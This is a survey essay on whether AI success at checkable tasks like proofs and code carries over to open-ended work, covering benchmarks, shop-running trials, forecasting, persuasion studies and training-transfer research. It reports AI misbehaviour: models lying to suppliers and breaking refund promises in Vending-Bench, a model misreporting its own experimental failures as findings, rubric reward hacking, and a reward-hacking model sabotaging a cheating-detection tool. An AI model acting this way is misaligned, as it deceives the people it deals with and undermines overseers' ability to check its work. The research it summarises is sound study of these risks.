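David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine learning company, makes a more radical objection in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). He argues that the profession gives its best jobs to people who prove hard theorems, although definitions and explanations are often worth more. He describes one of his own best theorems as shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Collas (2026),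 in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly calls human understanding the product of mathematical work and theorems its residue.

If Bessis is right, mathematics includes an open-ended task, choosing concepts, as well as a formal one, proving theorems. Lean can check a proof, but no program can judge whether a definition is fruitful, and mathematicians may need decades to find out. Karpathy's thesis would then imply that AI will progress more slowly at choosing concepts than at proving theorems. Bessis's complaint about how mathematicians reward one another would apply even without machines, so it would be unfair to accuse him of inventing this distinction to belittle them.

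The distinction is less sharp in practice. Gowers's example of a missing property between P and Q shows that solving a hard problem often requires inventing new concepts. The Riemann proof depends on almost 1.5 million definitions and other statements in Lean, by Rubinstein's count. Many come from the existing library, and most are probably of no interest outside the proof, but mathematicians have barely begun to look for the exceptions.

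In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) answered a related complaint, that the October results had no use. He knew of no direct practical application, but he thought mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for them, some practical, as they had with earlier mathematics. He gave this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the subject, unless people are content to leave understanding to AI as well.

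Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about advanced AI, concluded from the Riemann proof that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Williams raises the possibility that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. These views are compatible because there is no definite test for whether a wedding is good.

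### Programs that must match an original

Programming has some of the same advantages as mathematics. A programmer who wants a function that takes 10 per cent off orders of £50 or more can write tests to check that £40 stays at £40, £50 becomes £45 and £100 becomes £90. A computer can then grade any attempt in a fraction of a second. But a program that had only stored those three answers would also pass, and a program that does calculate the discount can pass every test and still be code that a reviewer would reject.

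An existing program makes a much more thorough test. Companies usually sell a video game as machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out, and keep the source code that their programmers wrote. Hobbyists recover readable source code by decompilation:

1. They pick one function from the game and write source code that might have produced it.
2. They translate it into machine code with the same compiler, or translation program, that the studio used.
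3. They compare the result with the original, byte by byte.
4. If the two differ, they use the mismatched instructions to revise their guess.

Rebuilding the source code of commercial games used to take teams of volunteers years. The work suits AI agents for the reasons Karpathy gave. They can start again freely, make thousands of attempts and grade each one automatically. By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to do it, and TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) attributes the success to automatic comparison with the original.

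A perfect match shows what the code does, but the code can still be hard to read because the compiler normally discards the programmers' comments and most of the names they chose. People or models then have to work out what each part is for and label it again. The volunteers also valued doing this together. According to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026), the site decomp.dev announced on 15 October that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

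Someone designing a new game has no original to compare it with. Tests can show that the game runs without crashing, but people have to play it to find out whether it is fun.

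## Paid work, forecasting and persuasion

Most paid work is more like designing a new game than rebuilding an old one, because the goal is often unclear at the start. A client who orders a logo or a market report may not know what they want until they see a draft they dislike. Sceptics who accept that machines can prove theorems often expect them to struggle with this kind of work.

### Two ways to grade a professional

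Two tests published in autumn 2025 gave very different impressions of how close AI was to doing such work. OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covered 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Others in the same occupation then compared a model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

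The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of these comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the experts would score a little over 50 per cent. GPT-5.4 was therefore well ahead of the experts on this measure.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the other test, came from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It used 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation and game development. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents received the same brief and files, and judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept their work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects,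 or 2.5 per cent. GPT-5 managed 1.7 per cent. In 45.6 per cent of the failures, the work was below a professional standard, and in 35.7 per cent it was incomplete.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models are good at producing, while many of the freelance projects required video, sound or three-dimensional models. GDPval also spelled out what the model needed to know, and found that models did better when given more context. In an ordinary job, working out what matters is often part of the task, as Dreyfus insisted.

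The standards differed too. Suppose a model produces a clearer slide presentation than the human expert, but one chart uses last year's figures. A judge comparing the two might still prefer the model's version, even though a client would send it back.

A newer test, GDPx, chooses its tasks differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing tasks by their share of the economy is a mistake, because the best models are too expensive to be worth using for many jobs. They used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering. Choosing tasks this way is sensible for finding out where AI is most valuable, but it gives little idea of how AI would do in an average office.

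### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

The freelance scores are too old to describe the models of late 2026. More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress and has tried giving its own work to AI models. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tested models on his own tasks, and they failed all of them. Epoch then built a larger test and gave it to six models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe it as 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

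*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best-performing models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Both still failed every task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised each piece of work if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones.

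In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their word limit so low that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but designed a chart too cluttered to read easily. The models were generally better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgement. Epoch had removed one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

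In November Epoch tested the next generation of models. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard, not even these two, which lead Epoch's combined benchmark index. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". Both statements can be true, because a document may look professional without meeting a particular employer's needs. Epoch is also a small organisation with exacting tastes, and it used only 11 tasks.

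Heavy users describe similar weaknesses. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. He finds these gaps hard to describe because they are no longer simple errors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra, though it solves extremely hard problems, has trouble working out what the user wanted.

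This evidence strongly supports the gap claim, because the models that fail to lay out a research group's charts to its satisfaction belong to the same families as those that solved famous problems in mathematics. It supports the barrier claim much less, since a model that meets two-thirds of an employer's requirements has not obviously reached a limit, and machines have already taken over one task from people.

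### Running a shop

In February 2025 the start-up Andon Labs released Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried.

Some runs went badly wrong, which the average doesn't show. Models often acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, and then failed to recover. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, and when the daily fee kept leaving its account, it tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime.

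A harder version, covering a full simulated year, followed in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro led with an average final balance of about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn $63,000. Opus 4.6 made some of its money by promising a customer a refund and then deciding not to pay it, and by lying to suppliers to get better prices. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and the simulated customers could not ruin its reputation. The bank balance was easy to check but a poor measure of whether the shop was well run.

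Real customers were harder to deal with. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800 in roughly a month. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15, and told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube, it stocked metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It also agreed to a discount for Anthropic employees, who made up almost all of its customers.

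In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models had better tools for tracking stock and customers and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop began to make a profit in most weeks. Anthropic gave more credit to these procedures than to the AI "chief executive" it had added as a supervisor, which approved too many generous requests. But the shopkeeper was still easy to persuade. It was ready to agree to a contract fixing the future price of onions until someone pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away nearly everything, including a PlayStation, and it lost more than $1,000.

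People did the physical work in these trials, and the models are now old, so the results set only a lower limit on what current models could do. They do show that the simulation was easier because its customers bought drinks according to a formula, while the journalists enjoyed finding out what they could get for free.

### A prediction about two skills

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the sceptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made predictions about two open tasks as part of a larger argument about whether greater intelligence brings greater power. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when people worked in teams, and especially when those teams had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for "persuading people to act against their own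 self-interest".

Their reason was that much of the error in these tasks is irreducible. Nobody can predict the scandal that decides an election, and they thought skilled people were already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve. In chess, by contrast, human limitations leave a machine plenty of room to do better.

The two predictions, about forecasting and persuasion, are valuable because the broader thesis is hard to test. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a companion essay, acknowledges that the worldview can sound almost tautological. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says the two predictions are already false or soon will be.

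### Forecasting

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The superforecasters who gave a 10 per cent chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026 scored (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 on that question. Someone who said 60 per cent would have scored 0.16. If nobody had solved one, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.36. Answering 50 per cent to everything always earns 0.25.

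A single question is a poor test of forecasting skill, because a sensible forecast can score worse than a reckless one. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, therefore averages scores over many questions. The questions are about events that have not yet happened, so models can't have read the answers. In October 2025, after adjustment for question difficulty, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). The institute extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

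Systems built around several models were also competitive in tournaments. One from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth out of more than 500 entrants in a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus in summer 2025.

These results support the prediction about forecasting, but they are a year old, and the models have improved greatly since. Even if AI has caught up with the experts exactly on schedule, that would be consistent with the prediction, which was that AI would not meaningfully outperform them.

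Elections may never provide clear evidence of whether AI forecasts them better than experts do. Suppose an AI system's Brier score is better than a human team's by 0.02 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the lead was not luck, researchers would need (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 216 independent questions. There are far fewer important elections than that, and forecasts about the same election tend to be right or wrong together. A claim that AI won't be shown to beat experts at forecasting elections could therefore hold even if AI is better at it.

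Forecasting is an open task because anything might affect the answer, but the answer can be checked once the event has happened. Developers can train a model on past questions whose answers came after the end of its training text. If Karpathy's thesis is right, progress should therefore be faster in forecasting than in running a shop. It should still be slower than in mathematics, because chance can make a good forecast score badly but cannot make a proof checker reject a valid proof.

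### Persuasion in experiments

The result for persuasion is clearer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

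| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, received pay for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then used more facts but did not become significantly more persuasive, and the AI remained 4.1 points ahead.

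The advantage came from volume. AI replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made AI write at human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information.

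For the fourth experiment, the researchers hired canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. This matters because the participants gave up real money, though not much.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

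### Persuasion outside the laboratory

These participants had agreed to sit and read, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

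Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. Their result is less informative about AI's skill at persuasion, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up. The open conversation shows how persuasive AI can be when someone is paying attention.

Attention was also scarce in the American midterm elections of November 2026. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign that used AI to exchange text messages with voters. Only 1.7 per cent replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those kept talking for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 contacted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence,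 since polls go wrong for many reasons and an advertisement can't answer a voter's objections.

AI may still make campaigning cheaper. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that language models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, quotes an estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is much smaller than the difference between a canvasser's wages and the cost of running a chatbot, because most people still ignore the message.

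### Scoring the persuasion forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning about persuasion was wrong, at least for written conversations. AI moved opinions 50% more than champion debaters did, which would have been impossible if trained people were already close to the limit of persuasion. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments was reliably better than AI.

Their prediction as worded is harder to score, because it concerned persuading people to act against their own interests. Giving a few pence to charity costs the donor something, but many people are glad to do it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to harmful persuasion in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In experiments with 3,996 Americans, models substantially increased belief in conspiracy theories when told to argue for them. But the models' arguments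 had little effect on the mock social media posts participants then wrote, and later corrections reversed the change in belief. Nobody has shown that AI is better than a skilled fraudster at talking people out of their savings, and this would be very hard to test ethically.

The condition about teams with simple tools also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who typed alone. The AI led because it delivered more facts faster, so a team of debaters with a searchable file of prepared arguments might have closed much of the gap.

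## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks

Models from the families that solved famous mathematical problems still fail a small research group's everyday tasks. Training on mathematics may not help with office work, or it may help too little. Researchers can find out which by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on another. If mathematical training also improves unrelated work, the claim that success in mathematics provides no evidence about that work is false for models trained this way.

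In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, asked in which fields beyond mathematics and coding developers could grade answers automatically, and how far training on graded tasks would improve performance on others. Her best guess was that automatic grading would spread to some new fields but cover only a small part of what people want from AI. She expected training on graded tasks to help enough elsewhere that a few hundred or a few thousand hand-picked examples would then make a model excellent in each of many other fields.

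### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of one open model only on mathematics problems. Two copies learned by supervised training to reproduce a stronger model's worked solutions. A third was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it whenever its own final answer was right. All three improved at mathematics. But on four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation, the reinforcement learning copy's average rose from the original model's 45.7 per cent to 53.2, while the supervised copies' averages fell to 21.1 and 29.0.

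The copy trained with reinforcement learning owed more than half of its gain to one of the four tests, and its ability to follow instructions hardly changed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning preserves other skills than that it improves them. It probably preserves them because it trains the model on answers the model already tends to give, while supervised training pulls the model towards another model's way of writing. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had changed the model's word probabilities much less than supervised training had.

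Supervised training seems to give better results when it goes on for longer. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) got similarly poor results after one pass through about 20,000 worked solutions. They then made seven more passes, and by the end the model's coding score had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent and its score on graduate-level science questions from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent.

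Ren and colleagues also trained the same model only on solutions to Countdown, a toy game in which players use arithmetic to reach a target number. Its coding score rose to 43.8 per cent and its science score to 53.0, although the game involves neither subject. They suggest that the model had learned habits such as checking its work and backtracking when an approach failed. Toner had earlier said that backtracking should be useful almost anywhere. Weaker models gained little from long worked solutions and seemed to copy mainly their length.

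*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found much less carryover when it compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement training. Scores rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points in the fields the training covered and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Training on mathematics improved coding, and training on coding improved mathematics, but neither improved answers to questions about law, finance and medicine. Individual models varied widely, though. One coding model gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 in other fields, while a larger model from the same family gained about 25 points in coding and 24 in other fields.

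Most of these tests have fixed answers, so they show whether skill carries over to another subject, not whether it carries over to work that is hard to check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the latter. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems. Another answered open-ended chat requests, and a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers scored its replies. The last column below gives the percentage of open-ended requests on which a language model judge preferred the copy's reply to one from an early GPT-4.

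| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, with answers checked | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat, with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics alone improved open-ended replies about 70 per cent as much as chat training did, and improved results on another test of conversation 45 per cent as much. Some of this improvement may be superficial, because the original model had never learned to answer as an assistant and almost any training might have taught it to. But under the no-evidence claim, there should have been no improvement at all. The results also support the gap claim, since another model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored only 65.0 on the same open-ended requests.

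The chat-trained copy's mathematics score is also surprising. It nearly matched the score of the copy trained on mathematics, even though the chat training used no reference answers. Useful habits of reasoning evidently don't have to come from formal tasks.

### From office work to software

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a larger model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, web research and documents, but no programming. The model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairing and extending real software, still rose by 5.8 percentage points, to 26.3 per cent.

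After training, the model kept better track of the original request and checked its results more often than before. The share of attempts in which it ran a formal test of its code nearly doubled. Reviewing a company's subscriptions and fixing a program both require these habits. A companion paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), reports improvements on five outside tests but cautions that some of the change may come simply from the model making more effort to attempt and finish tasks.

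The same group later trained a stronger model on 1,700 programming tasks. As Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) report in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, its scores rose on all six outside coding tests, including one that requires building complete systems. On that test, its successes rose from one in 20 to five in 20, although none of its training tasks were as long. The original model's failures on another test were mostly near misses, with half passing at least 86 per cent of the required checks. The training reward was the fraction of new requirements met, but it dropped to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before.

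Both papers come from Surge AI, which sells training data and has an interest in showing that training on a few expert-written tasks improves a model a lot. The skill carried over from one occupation to another, but this was transfer between checkable tasks, since programs graded both the office tasks and the software tests.

### Grading with rubrics

A task doesn't need a single right answer to be checkable. Toner's example is a poem that has to meet certain constraints, which a program can easily verify. It is harder to check whether the poem is good, and for judgements like that developers increasingly use a second language model as the grader.

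Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave the grader a rubric, a list of 7 to 20 things to look for in the answer to a particular question. One version of their reward is

reward = total weight of the items satisfied / total weight of all items

Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain. The rubric might give a weight of 1.0 to advising an emergency call, 0.7 to asking about other symptoms, 0.3 to explaining possible causes and 0.9 to avoiding false claims. An answer that does everything except ask about symptoms scores 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76. That score can then serve as the reward for training the model, as correctness does in mathematics.

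In a test on medical conversations, a model trained with rubrics scored 35.9 per cent, compared with 23.9 per cent for one trained with a grader that marked each answer out of ten. The method that succeeded in mathematics therefore also works on vaguer tasks with a different grader, which counts against the method claim. But the grader can now make mistakes, and training rewards a model for exploiting them. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

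*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that happened. One medical experiment used an inexpensive, weak grader and compared its decisions with those of three stronger models. Early in training, all three rejected 39 per cent of the rubric items for which the model being trained had newly earned credit. By the end, they rejected 65 per cent. A typical error was to give full credit to an answer that covered only half of what an item required. With a better grader, the rejection rate stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

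Even a grader that applied the rubric well could reward worse answers. When the three strong models judged with the rubric, they chose the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of medical prompts, but without it they chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight was for things an answer should include, because it is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could go wrong.

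Researchers are trying to fix this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests a method that hides a random selection of the rubric's items at each training step, so that the list keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric before training begins. Mahmoud and colleagues used a fairly small model, and their judges were also language models, so the exact percentages may not apply to the largest developers' systems. The difficulty of writing down everything that matters is more general, and it resembles the one Dreyfus described.

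### Tidy tasks and messy ones

Automatic tests can fail good work and pass bad work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has studied this mostly in software. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also scored tasks for messiness, using 16 features such as irreversible mistakes, limited resources and unclear criteria for success.

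Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that no model in METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half of the tasks. But the paper also found that models were improving at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. This pattern supports the gap claim and counts against the barrier claim. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that even its messier tasks are cleaner than most jobs, which involve other people and have no automatic score.

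For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR also had four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a shared project, review 296 contributions by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some contributions were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't properly do what they were supposed to. According to daily.dev's summary of the study, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

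METR doesn't call this a fundamental limit, because the agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the result shows that test scores overstated their usefulness but doesn't show how current models would do. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests can also reject solutions that work just as well as the expected one, because programmers often write tests for one particular change.

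### Puzzles that nobody has practised

François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, designed a test in 2019 to separate intelligence from practice. He argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a single task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data. He proposed judging intelligence by how efficiently a system learns something new, which sceptics can measure.

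François Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of small puzzles with coloured grids. A solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed space with yellow. Most people can do this without training. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

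| Version | What is new | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2019 | The original grids | GPT-4o, about 5% in 2024 | OpenAI's o3, 88% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 | Several rules that interact | o3, about 3% | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, about 85% in February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | Small games without instructions | Leading models, under 1% | |

The first version lasted five years and the second less than one. In the third, a player has to discover the controls and the goal by experimenting, and the score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people need. Its first results predate the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models, so they show how hard the games were at release but are a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 would do.

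The results on the first two versions of ARC-AGI are evidence against the view that models can only repeat patterns from their training. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model learns efficiently. According to Toner, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and then used an undisclosed method to choose an answer. Developers can also generate similar puzzles and train on them, because a program can check every grid. And ARC-AGI tests novelty only within a closed world, so a high score doesn't show that a model can cope with an open one.

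Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that the field needs better ways to interpret such scores. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they can't rely on their subjects to explain themselves either. The interview describes Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The horse was reacting to the questioner's unconscious movements, and it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

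The equivalent control for a language model is to change a question so that a shortcut no longer works, as Li and colleagues did with their paired questions about walking and driving. In the abstract of her 2025 NeurIPS lecture, Mitchell attributes part of the gap between high test scores and trouble with real tasks to neglect of such methods. Her argument also applies to sceptics' examples of failure, because a badly designed test can hide an ability as easily as it can suggest one that isn't there.

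### Building in one skill at a time

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks developers' spending shows how little skill carries over. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes an industry of companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. Human workers don't need special training for every program they may use. If models were about to learn on the job as people do, he argues, building in these skills beforehand would be pointless.

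Patel's example comes from a dinner with a biologist, whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argued that laboratories prepare their slides differently and the tasks vary too, so nobody would find it worthwhile to train a model for each task, whereas an employee just learns them.

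In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) concludes that models will have to acquire many skills through use in the real economy, because there are no customer reactions to learn from until there is a product. He cites one supplier's account of an engineer spending a week building an environment to correct a single observed failure. He also says that most work lacks suitable material to practise on. The internet holds a great deal of actual computer code, but mostly only advice about how to negotiate or raise money. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

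Developers' spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematics greatly improved conversational skill, but training on conversation improved it more. A company that wanted the best chatbot would therefore pay for direct practice even though much of the skill carried over. Patel considers the related reply that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it at work. He accepts this for using a browser but not for knowledge specific to each workplace, and the cluttered chart in Epoch's trial supports him.

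Reed wrote in May 2026 that he had seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning generalises broadly. The office-work experiment, published three months later, is some evidence that it does, but not that a model could learn a whole job this way. His argument about missing data would hold even if transfer were strong, because general habits of checking and planning don't supply information about what a particular customer wants.

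Neither writer claims there is a barrier. Patel expects machines that can do nearly all knowledge work within a decade or two, and thinks human-level learning on the job may take another five to ten years.

Toner's forecast has held up fairly well. Developers did extend automatic grading to more fields, using rubrics and programs that check office work, and these graders still leave out most of what people want done. She was also right that small, hand-picked sets of tasks could have effects well beyond their subject. But she expected excellent performance across a much wider range of fields, and a rise to 26.3 per cent on a software test falls short of that. By late 2026 the best models produced excellent work in many fields, but not reliably, as Epoch's trials found.

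### Conduct carries over too

Training on checkable tasks can change how a model behaves on other tasks. Ren and colleagues found that training on long mathematical solutions made their models more willing to answer harmful requests. While thinking, the models would justify answering, for instance by deciding that the request was for educational purposes. The effect was much smaller when the researchers trained on only the final solutions, without the thinking, so the cause seems to have been the habit of reasoning at length, not the mathematics.

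A model that learns to cheat on checkable tasks can also start to misbehave on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. One trick was to make the program exit early so that the grader counted it as a pass. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 per cent of the time.

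After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable worked better. It still cheated on the tests but mostly did not misbehave elsewhere. The researchers' explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions learns that it is the sort of system that does bad things, while a model with permission to cheat does not. The experiment made cheating unusually likely, so it shows that cheating in training can lead to wider misbehavior, but not how often it does.

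Good conduct can carry over as well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) describes training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Giving advice is quite different from acting, but the training cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

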